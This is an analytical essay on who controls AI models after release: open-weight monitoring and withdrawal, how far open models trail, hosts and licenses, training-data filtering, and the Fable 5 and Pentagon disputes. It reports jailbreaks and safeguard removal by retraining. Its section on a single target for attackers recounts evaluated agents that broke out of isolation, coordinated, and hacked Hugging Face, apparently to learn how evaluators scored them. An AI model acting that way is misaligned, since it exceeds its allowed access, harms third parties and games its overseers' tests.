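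| Defaults | Strong against accidents, weak against deliberate misuse | The host sets the filters, but customers choose the host | Useful against accidents, but users can remove them in minutes |
| Access control | None | Each host can refuse a customer, who can get the same model elsewhere | Only until the first copy leaks |
| Withdrawal | Maintainers can stop updates, not use | One host can stop offering the model, but others can continue | None |

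**Monitoring.** PyTorch's maintainers can't see what users do, and users could delete any reporting function the maintainers added. A company that hosts an open-weight model has to process requests in readable form, as a closed lab does, so it can run classifiers and look for patterns of misuse. But an attacker can split the work among several companies hosting the same model, and the developer, who knows the model best, may see none of it. If people run the model on their own machines, nobody else sees the requests. If they rent the machines, the cloud company sees a bill similar to those of thousands of other customers.

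**Defaults.** Developers train most open models to refuse harmful requests, and this training works like a default setting. A school that builds a homework tutor has no reason to remove it, but someone who wants harmful answers can retrain the model. Gomes cites an AISI finding that this takes only a few dozen examples and a few minutes. Retraining may not be necessary. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again. A host can also screen requests with a separate classifier that customers can't switch off, though they can look for a host without one.

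**Access control.** Anyone can download PyTorch. A company hosting an open-weight model can check identities as strictly as Anthropic does, but customers it rejects can get the same model from another host, while customers rejected by a closed lab have to use a different model. Developers can also vet people before letting them download the weights. Meta tried this in February 2023 by giving its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. Many developers now release weights without vetting anyone. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government can run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on a classified network without connecting to OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy.

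**Withdrawal.** A framework's maintainers can stop fixing an old version, which makes it less convenient over time but doesn't prevent anyone from using it. One host can drop an open model, but others can keep offering it. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer, which nobody could do to an open model. AISI lists this as a benefit of open models, since providers can't change or discontinue them. A hospital that builds its software around an open model won't lose it because of a dispute in Washington.

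The developer still controls the next model. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that a company that publishes weights, but not the data or computing power behind them, has shared a product without sharing the ability to make another. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API. Users can keep the older models, but they can't force Alibaba to publish the weights of a better one.

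### How far open models trail

Open release weakens the controls on closed models too, because a customer whom Anthropic or OpenAI refuses may find an open substitute. The size of this effect depends on how good the substitute is, which researchers usually express as how long open models take to match closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open model, Raschka looked for the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score overall, 368.

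The lag changes from day to day, so an average over several months is more informative than the figure for any one day. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the other 29 days of lag built up afterward because no better open model was released. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026, so open models have not been steadily catching up in general ability.

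Open models are further behind in hacking. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on 70 short tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind, so by this measure the gap has narrowed.

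The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Z.ai announced a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and beat Fable 5, which was two months old. This result overstates how close GLM-5.3 was to the best models. In October, Epoch AI combined several cybersecurity tests and found GLM-5.3 to be six to seven months behind them.

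These estimates compare only models that are already public, and as Raschka notes, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. They also give little information about price. AISI estimated that one run of the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker with many possible targets may prefer 70 runs with it to one run with Opus 4.5 for about the same price. Goemans and colleagues add that extra computation can partly make up for a weaker model's disadvantage, so a patient attacker may not need to break through a closed model's safeguards.

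A lag of a few months can still be useful. Suppose again that defenders with early access fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month. They would fix about 34% of the original flaws in four months and 52% in seven. However, a fix protects only people who have installed it. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could create working attacks from Firefox security fixes that the developers had published but not yet sent to users. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Once attackers have a model like this, publishing a fix can briefly make users less safe.

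When an open model matches a closed lab's model, the lab's refusals lose most of their effect. In the earlier illustrative formula, one operator prevented 28% of the harm, assuming that only a tenth of what it stopped happened elsewhere. If nine-tenths happened elsewhere because a free model worked equally well, the operator would prevent about 3%.

### Where people run open models

How much control survives after release depends heavily on how many people use the model through a host rather than running it themselves, and nobody has measured this well. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads, but download counts are a poor guide. A company that starts a hundred servers may download the same file a hundred times, and a host can serve a million people from one download.

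Large models need expensive hardware, which pushes people toward hosts. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill four 80-gigabyte H100s. A working system also needs memory for the text it is processing, so the hardware would cost more than $100,000 at $25,000 per chip. Few individuals would buy it, but a criminal group could rent eight H100s for about $16 an hour, at an illustrative hourly price of $2 each.

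Even professional testers often run open models through hosting firms. Epoch AI's records show that it used Fireworks and Together for some open models. Most organizations in the survey that Futurum Group cites used managed cloud platforms, but that result covers closed models too.

Smaller models are much easier to run privately. Gomes describes how programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on ordinary computers. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. If that continues, a hobbyist in late 2027 could run a model at home that is about as capable as the best models of late 2026.

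Anyone on the internet can reach some of these private machines. In January 2026, the security firms SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 such computers running Ollama in 130 countries. On nearly half, the model could use tools to do things like run programs or fetch data, as well as produce text. By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, so many owners had probably changed that setting, perhaps without realizing that strangers could then use their model.

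The scan gives a minimum for the number of private machines, since it can't find computers behind a firewall. It doesn't measure how much people use the machines. Many are probably hobby projects that run small models a few times a week, so they may account for a tiny share of all requests. They are still useful to an attacker, who can send requests through someone else's computer without an account, a bill or a provider that keeps logs.

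Demand for hosting lets companies publish a model and still keep some control over how people use it. Foster analyzes openness in AI as a business relationship, similar to outsourcing, between the firms that build models and the firms that use them. A developer gives away one part of the product for strategic reasons, and its influence then varies by customer. A bank with its own servers can download the weights and run the model itself. A small company without suitable hardware has to rent it from a provider, which can set prices, choose which version to offer and close accounts. OpenAI published gpt-oss on Hugging Face and on Microsoft's cloud at the same time, so customers could choose between running the model independently and the convenience of a hosted service.

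The firm with this control need not be the developer. Krywko (2026) reports in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July because it had too little computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the model on their own machines, so Moonshot gained users it couldn't have served itself but couldn't see or refuse them.

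### Hubs, hosting terms and licenses

A model hub can make a dangerous model harder to find. Hugging Face lets the owner of a model "gate" it, so users must share their contact details and accept the owner's terms before downloading it. The owner can approve everyone automatically or review each request. Gating creates a record of who took a copy, but as the LLaMA leak showed, one approved person can pass the file to everyone else.

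Removal has similar limits. In May 2025, after pressure from payment companies, the image-generator hub Civitai banned models designed to imitate real people. Many of these models produced sexual images of people without their consent. Users saved copies, and the news site 404 Media later found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face. Removal would be more effective if hubs shared lists of removed files, since an exact copy is easy to recognize, but even a slight change to the weights would produce a file that doesn't match.

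*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that hubs should also reward thorough safety documentation with verification badges or more prominent placement, and that the most capable models should face stricter disclosure and licensing requirements. These measures could influence companies that want customers, but they would do little about someone who uploads a model with its safeguards removed and relies on word of mouth. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet shown whether such measures reduce misuse.

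Hosts typically forbid illegal uses in their terms of service and can close an account without going to court, so their terms are easier to enforce than a license on a file the user already has. But monitoring costs money and annoys customers who have confidential data, and a host that monitors less can advertise better privacy. Competition among hosts of the same model could therefore weaken their checks, unless a law requires all of them to meet the same standard.

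A license restricts only what the developer chose to forbid. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT license and OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, two standard software licenses that let people use the model for almost anything. Using GLM-5.3 to attack a company is a crime, but it doesn't breach the license. Other developers attach restrictions, but lawsuits to enforce them seem to be rare, and a developer would first have to discover a breach on a machine it can't monitor. The restrictions mainly affect companies that have lawyers and could be hurt by a lawsuit.

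Liability law could put more pressure on the same companies. Gomes notes that the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and that a firm may be liable for defects if it sells a product built on an open model or substantially modifies one. Free software shared outside commercial activity is exempt. A hosting firm might therefore add safeguards to avoid claims, while an anonymous volunteer who publishes a less restricted version would face little risk of a claim.

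The EU's AI Act has a related gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Retraining a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take far too little computation to qualify as significant.

### Choices before release

Developers have the most control over an open model just before they release it. Users can easily undo refusal training, so some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

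O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. For some, they first removed training text that could help someone develop a biological weapon. A list of technical terms flagged documents that might be dangerous, and a classifier then checked those documents. Matching terms takes little compute, so doing it first made it practical to filter a very large collection of text.

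The filtered models contained much less knowledge of the dangerous topics than the ordinary ones, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then trained the models on the missing material, as an attacker might. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail after a few dozen steps.

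This makes the attacker's job harder, though mostly not because of the computing required. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. At the useful speed assumed earlier, one H100 could do that in under nine hours, for less than $20. Finding hundreds of millions of tokens of relevant text and knowing which parts are correct would be harder. That would probably defeat most amateurs, though it might not stop a government laboratory with its own experts and documents.

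Filtering training data also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information there, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use it. A more capable model would presumably make better use of the same documents. Filtering therefore works best if the dangerous material is also hard to find elsewhere.

The method would be harder to apply to hacking. Biological weapons involve specialized facts that most users never need, but the ability to exploit software builds on the ability to write and understand it. A developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what programmers pay for. Developers can still avoid training that specifically improves a model's hacking, but Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments, according to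 Axios.

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Baptista and Chen report that it also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. The screening and monitoring systems protect Z.ai's own service, but nobody who downloads the weights has to use them. At the rate of repair assumed above, the two-week delay is enough to fix only about 5% of the flaws.

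Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but the finding fits AISI's experience with earlier open models.

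### Should developers withhold the most dangerous models?

Some critics think it is too late to control AI by restricting a few suppliers. According to Ansari's summary, Alexander (2026) argues that efficient open models have made control through computing power partly obsolete, because people no longer depend on a few cloud firms to run a capable model. Just Security similarly argues that China's open models have exposed the limits of an American strategy of denying access to technology, since the spread of models is much harder to contain than that of physical goods.

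Alexander's premise is largely right about using models but less convincing about creating them. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, one of the leading open models of early 2026. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and about a seventeenth of 10²⁶. At the useful speed assumed earlier, the training would still take about 1,700 H100s running for 100 days, more than twice the number of chips that triggers the US license requirement of November 2026. A government that can refuse chips to a developer can still affect which open models appear, even if it can't control who uses them afterward.

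This leverage may not last. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. The 1,700 chips needed now would fall to about 190 in two years at the low end of that range, or to 28 in one year at the high end. Regulators could lower their thresholds for a while, but eventually they would have to monitor clusters owned by thousands of ordinary companies.

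Gomes argues that restricting open weights may make people less safe, because organizations that can't get models openly may turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or foreign providers, where nobody can supervise them. The evidence offered is the smuggling of Nvidia chips and a Gartner survey in which 69% of organizations knew or suspected that their employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns a restriction on open weights. The employees in the survey were using public AI services, many of which have filters and logs.

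The aftermath of the US order against Fable 5 is better evidence that users move to other models. Lawfare reports that the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and that the American defense contractor Palantir urged customers to use open models to "control their fate". These companies were promoting their own products, so their statements don't show how many customers left. Customers could consider open models only because developers had published good ones. If no developer released the weights of a model with a particular dangerous ability, people who wanted that ability would have fewer ways to get it.

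Gomes also argues that restricting weights misses the real weakness, which is that anyone who can retrain a model can remove its safeguards. Researchers showed this on a closed model too, using OpenAI's retraining service to undo the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But OpenAI, unlike a developer that has released its weights, can inspect the examples a customer submits, screen the retrained model's answers and close the account.

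Gomes's strongest point is about countries that can't train their own models. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the kind of chips that AI needs. For the rest, an open model that runs on local servers may be the only alternative to sending citizens' data abroad. That is a good reason not to restrict open models in general, but a weaker reason to publish one that can break into computers unaided, because a health ministry that wants to translate leaflets can use a less capable model. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, which narrows the disagreement with those who would withhold only a few models.

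Supporters of withholding argue that attackers gain more than defenders from an open release. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, who thinks the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open models with advanced hacking skills.

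Defenders of openness reply that many of the people who protect software can't get into the closed labs' programs. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have these tools too, and Anthropic's verification rules do exclude some of them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. All the main advocates have a stake in the outcome, since Hugging Face depends on open models and Anthropic and OpenAI depend on closed ones.

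The disagreement is partly about marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2024 review that found little evidence of added risk for the most commonly cited kinds of misuse. Open models have become much better at hacking since then, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that a downloaded model can now carry out a specific attack. But the experiment was a test by researchers, so it doesn't show how many criminals use GLM-5.3, or how many of them would have managed with an older model or their own skills.

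The evidence seems strong enough to justify delaying the release of models that are much better at hacking than anything already public, particularly if vetted defenders can use them in the meantime. It does little to justify withholding models that only match what people can already download, since that would inconvenience honest users while barely hindering attackers. A delay also requires cooperation among the few labs able to train the more capable models, because a release by any one of them would end it.

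A government could delay an open release only by requiring developers to get permission before they upload the weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, most of which the US government has since removed, would not have done this, because it controlled only weights that developers had not made public. A government could enforce such a requirement only against developers within its reach, so the decision on a model like GLM-5.3 would rest mainly with China.

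## Who decides, and for what purposes

China can decide whether its developers release open models that are good at hacking, but it need not base that decision on safety. It might block a release to keep an advantage over its rivals, or allow a release to reduce American companies' sales. Anyone else who controls a leverage point can use it for purposes unrelated to safety.

Safety measures at a leverage point work because a few organizations can intervene. If thousands of companies offered equally good models, no small group of them could keep a dangerous user out. But a company that can close a criminal's account could use the same means against a competitor or a critic of the government. These firms, and the states that can give them orders, therefore have power over everyone who depends on them. Whether that power makes people safer depends on who decides how to use it and under what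 rules.

The more effective a leverage point is against attackers, the more damage its owner can do by misusing it. This trade-off is hard to avoid. An operator prevents more harm when the people it refuses can't go elsewhere, but that also leaves a hospital with no alternative if a lab cuts it off by mistake.

### Microsoft and Israeli surveillance

On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that Israel's military intelligence Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced that its standard terms prohibit such use and that the law firm Covington & Burling would review the allegations with help from technical consultants.

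In September, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Brad Smith, the company's president, explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers had examined only Microsoft's own records, such as financial statements and staff messages, not the customer's data. Their finding that Israel's defense ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services supported parts of The Guardian's report.

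Microsoft might never have acted without The Guardian's reporting. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information the company couldn't get because of its privacy commitments. Microsoft could confirm from billing records that the ministry was storing data in the Netherlands, but not that the data consisted of civilians' phone calls.

Smith wrote that Microsoft had reviewed the decision with the ministry, but mentioned no independent appeal. He described the decision as one that every company makes about what to offer its customers. By that reasoning alone, Microsoft could have cut the unit off or kept serving it regardless of the evidence. The people whose calls the unit recorded had no contract with Microsoft.

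The unit may have found a substitute provider before Microsoft acted. According to Guardian reporting republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appeared to move the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to questions. If the transfer went ahead, Microsoft's withdrawal did not end the surveillance.

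### The export order on Fable 5

The US government's order against Fable 5 in June 2026 began with a complaint from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's researchers found a way around the new model's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on a call with White House officials, who encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

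Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but it also rents computers to the company, resells Claude and makes competing models. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these interests, if any, influenced Jassy. He told Bessent he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other labs' models.

On June 12, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A source at the company told Axios the officials gave no details of the threat. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

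Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes an export license requirement on a particular company without public consultation. Just Security notes that the Commerce Department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The order covered foreigners living in the United States because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as exporting it to their home countries.

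Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation meant to keep exports from military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm considers it unprecedented to use these grounds to require a license for every foreigner worldwide. Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought existing law was not enough.

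The government did not publish its evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon's researchers had prompted the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the exploit task to at least eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all succeeded. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

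Officials thought Anthropic had been overconfident. A source familiar with their thinking said they would not have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. The public evidence supports Anthropic's view that this jailbreak was minor, though much of it comes from Anthropic.

It was unclear how anyone could appeal. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standards he had applied, whether his department had tested other companies' models in the same way, and who could restore access. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore did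 not settle whether the order was lawful.

Most customers had substitutes in the meantime, because the order did not affect Anthropic's older models or its competitors' products. Organizations abroad that used Mythos to defend their systems probably had fewer good options. Lutnick exempted some Mythos 5 users on June 26 but reserved the right to change the list of exempt users "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

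The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, ending an order that had lasted 18 days. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for these and future models. He could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work. The order thus gave the government influence over Anthropic's releases that continued after it ended.

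The order may have influenced other companies too. Mayer Brown reports that on June 26 another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the order had created "a de-facto licensing regime".

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic tried to restrict how a government used its model. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the military prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes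 possible.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the company couldn't see the department's requests, or change or shut down a model running on the department's systems. In practice, the department's access was closer to having its own copy of the model than to using a hosted service.

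On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Read literally, the announcement would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have military contracts, from renting computers to Anthropic.

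The designation rested on a law that Congress had passed to prevent adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo written after the public announcements. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic presented evidence that it lacked the access to do this, the department argued that the company might tamper with a future version. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

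Anthropic had 30 days to appeal to the department, but the exclusion took effect immediately, so the company sued. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures 17 days later, on March 26, and in August ruled for the company on most of its claims. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand and had gone beyond the law. The department remained free to choose another supplier.

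Anthropic lost a parallel case over the department's exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion on September 25, Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the vote as 2–1 and quotes the majority's view that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk. The ruling concerned Claude's use in the department's own systems, including by contractors, but not Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. Anthropic was considering a further appeal, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

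The Pentagon seems to have found substitutes fairly easily. Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. MeriTalk reports that by June 2026, Michael considered the move away from Anthropic about two-thirds complete. Anthropic's limits therefore probably did little to prevent the uses it objected to, unless the new suppliers imposed similar ones.

Hegseth objected to unelected technology executives having a veto over military operations. The objection is serious, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. However, a company that refuses to sell its product for two purposes doesn't control military operations, because the army can buy from someone else. Hegseth would have had a better case if no other company could supply a comparable model, because Anthropic's contract terms would then have worked much like national policy.

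### A single target for attackers

A widely used service is an attractive target even if everyone in charge of it has good intentions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluators would score them.

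According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database, computing clusters and some code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company's AI-based monitoring detected the intrusion and that the company used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days after Hugging Face's public disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

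*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets. An attacker who did could hide a fault in a popular model and wait for thousands of companies to download it. The safetensors format would keep out hidden code but not altered weights. One advantage of distributing models so widely is that people who already had a copy could keep using it and compare it with the new one.

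Some safety measures create new targets, such as stored conversations and passport scans, and an emergency off-switch could be another. After the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. Such a switch might help contain runaway agents, but a hacker or an official could also use it to interrupt a service that millions of people rely on. Lieu had signed the June letter asking who decides when a model may return.

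### Rules that protect incumbents

Safety rules can also help established companies keep out new ones. When Anthropic released Fable 5, the model's safeguards limited the help it gave to people developing advanced language models, and users couldn't see when this happened. After protests, the company promised to notify users whenever the safeguards sent such a request to an older model. Willison quotes the company's explanation that it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, and its admission that choosing them was "the wrong tradeoff".

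A developer that limits outside research has a conflict of interest, even when the limits are visible. It may have good reasons to slow down dangerous research, but it also benefits when it slows down its competitors. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that the AI researcher Jeremy Howard criticized Anthropic for giving its own research more freedom than research by outsiders.

Competition authorities have found similar conflicts in the partnerships between cloud firms and AI labs. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud firms had gained rights to a share of the labs' revenue and some rights to be consulted or to control certain decisions. The labs had agreed to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The staff warned that these deals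 could make it harder for labs to switch providers, reduce other developers' access to computing power and engineers, and give the cloud firms sensitive information that their rivals lacked. They did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

In July 2025, an investigation into ordinary cloud services by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that AWS and Microsoft each had up to 30–40% of British customers' spending, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year. Fees for moving data and technical differences between the services discouraged switching. The CMA has been less concerned about cloud companies' partnerships with AI labs. In March 2025, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had influence over the lab but had not gained control of it.

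These findings complicate proposals to use cloud firms as gatekeepers. A lab that has promised to spend billions with one provider can't easily leave if the provider treats it unfairly. Regulators could make switching easier, but this would also help customers whom a provider refuses for good reasons.

The cost of complying with safety rules could also favor large companies. If a required set of tests costs $5 million, a company with annual revenue of $100 billion would spend 0.005% of it on the tests, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend half. Rules that apply only to very large training runs avoid much of this problem, because anyone who can afford such a run can probably afford the tests. The problem is greater for start-ups that build on other companies' models, because they may have to satisfy each supplier's requirements to get access.

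### Limiting the power

Published rules let people know in advance what could end their access, and let outsiders check whether a decision followed them. Microsoft could point to a standing ban on mass surveillance in its terms. Anthropic had no published standard from which it could have predicted Lutnick's order. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish the technical features that concern it, so every developer would know when its model might need a license.

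Publishing everything would help attackers, since Anthropic has warned that visible safeguards may be easier to work around. A lab could publish what it forbids and what happens to customers who break the rules, but keep the details of its detectors secret. It could also tell users when a safeguard has changed an answer without revealing exactly what triggered it.

Rules don't help much if officials ignore them. The law behind Hegseth's first designation required him to consult other officials, notify Congress, and conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The government conceded procedural errors, and Lin found nothing in its records about which less intrusive measures it had considered.

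A narrow trigger limits the situations in which a company or government can use its power. After the Fable order, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
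- how easily other people could find it

The jailbreak in Amazon's report would probably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. If the scale had existed in June, officials would have found it harder to justify withdrawing the whole model. But these companies are helping to write a standard for judging their own products, so they have an interest in making intervention rare. A trigger designed for software attacks might also miss a new kind of danger.

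Appeals have to be fast to be useful. Lin's first order came 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is quick for a court, but the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. A law could let officials act immediately in an emergency but make their order expire after ten days unless an independent panel renewed it. The panel would need technical experts who were allowed to see secret evidence. Companies' decisions need a similar check. Anthropic, for example, itself decides whether to accept people who reapply to its cybersecurity program after it has rejected them.

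Outside auditors can examine evidence that a company or government won't publish, but they are less convincing if they depend on either one. Microsoft, for example, selected the law firm that reviewed its dealings with Israel. CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong, but CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order. Amodei has called for third-party assessment before the government blocks a model. Those assessors would need secure funding and the right to publish findings that embarrass either side.

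Dividing knowledge among several organizations also protects against misuse. A cloud firm can know who rents its chips and how many, a lab can check requests to its model, and a regulator can hold the results of safety tests. An official who wanted to spy on a political opponent would then need help from several of them, and any one could refuse or alert a court. In the United States, constitutional limits on searches may prevent the government from making cloud firms inspect their customers' data.

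Dividing knowledge can also hide abuse. Microsoft didn't know what Unit 8200 was storing, partly because it had promised not to look. The protection is weaker when one company has several roles, as Amazon does with Anthropic. A government with authority over all the organizations could order each to hand over what it knows. Most of the largest cloud firms and leading labs are American, so the US government could combine what they know about many of their customers abroad.
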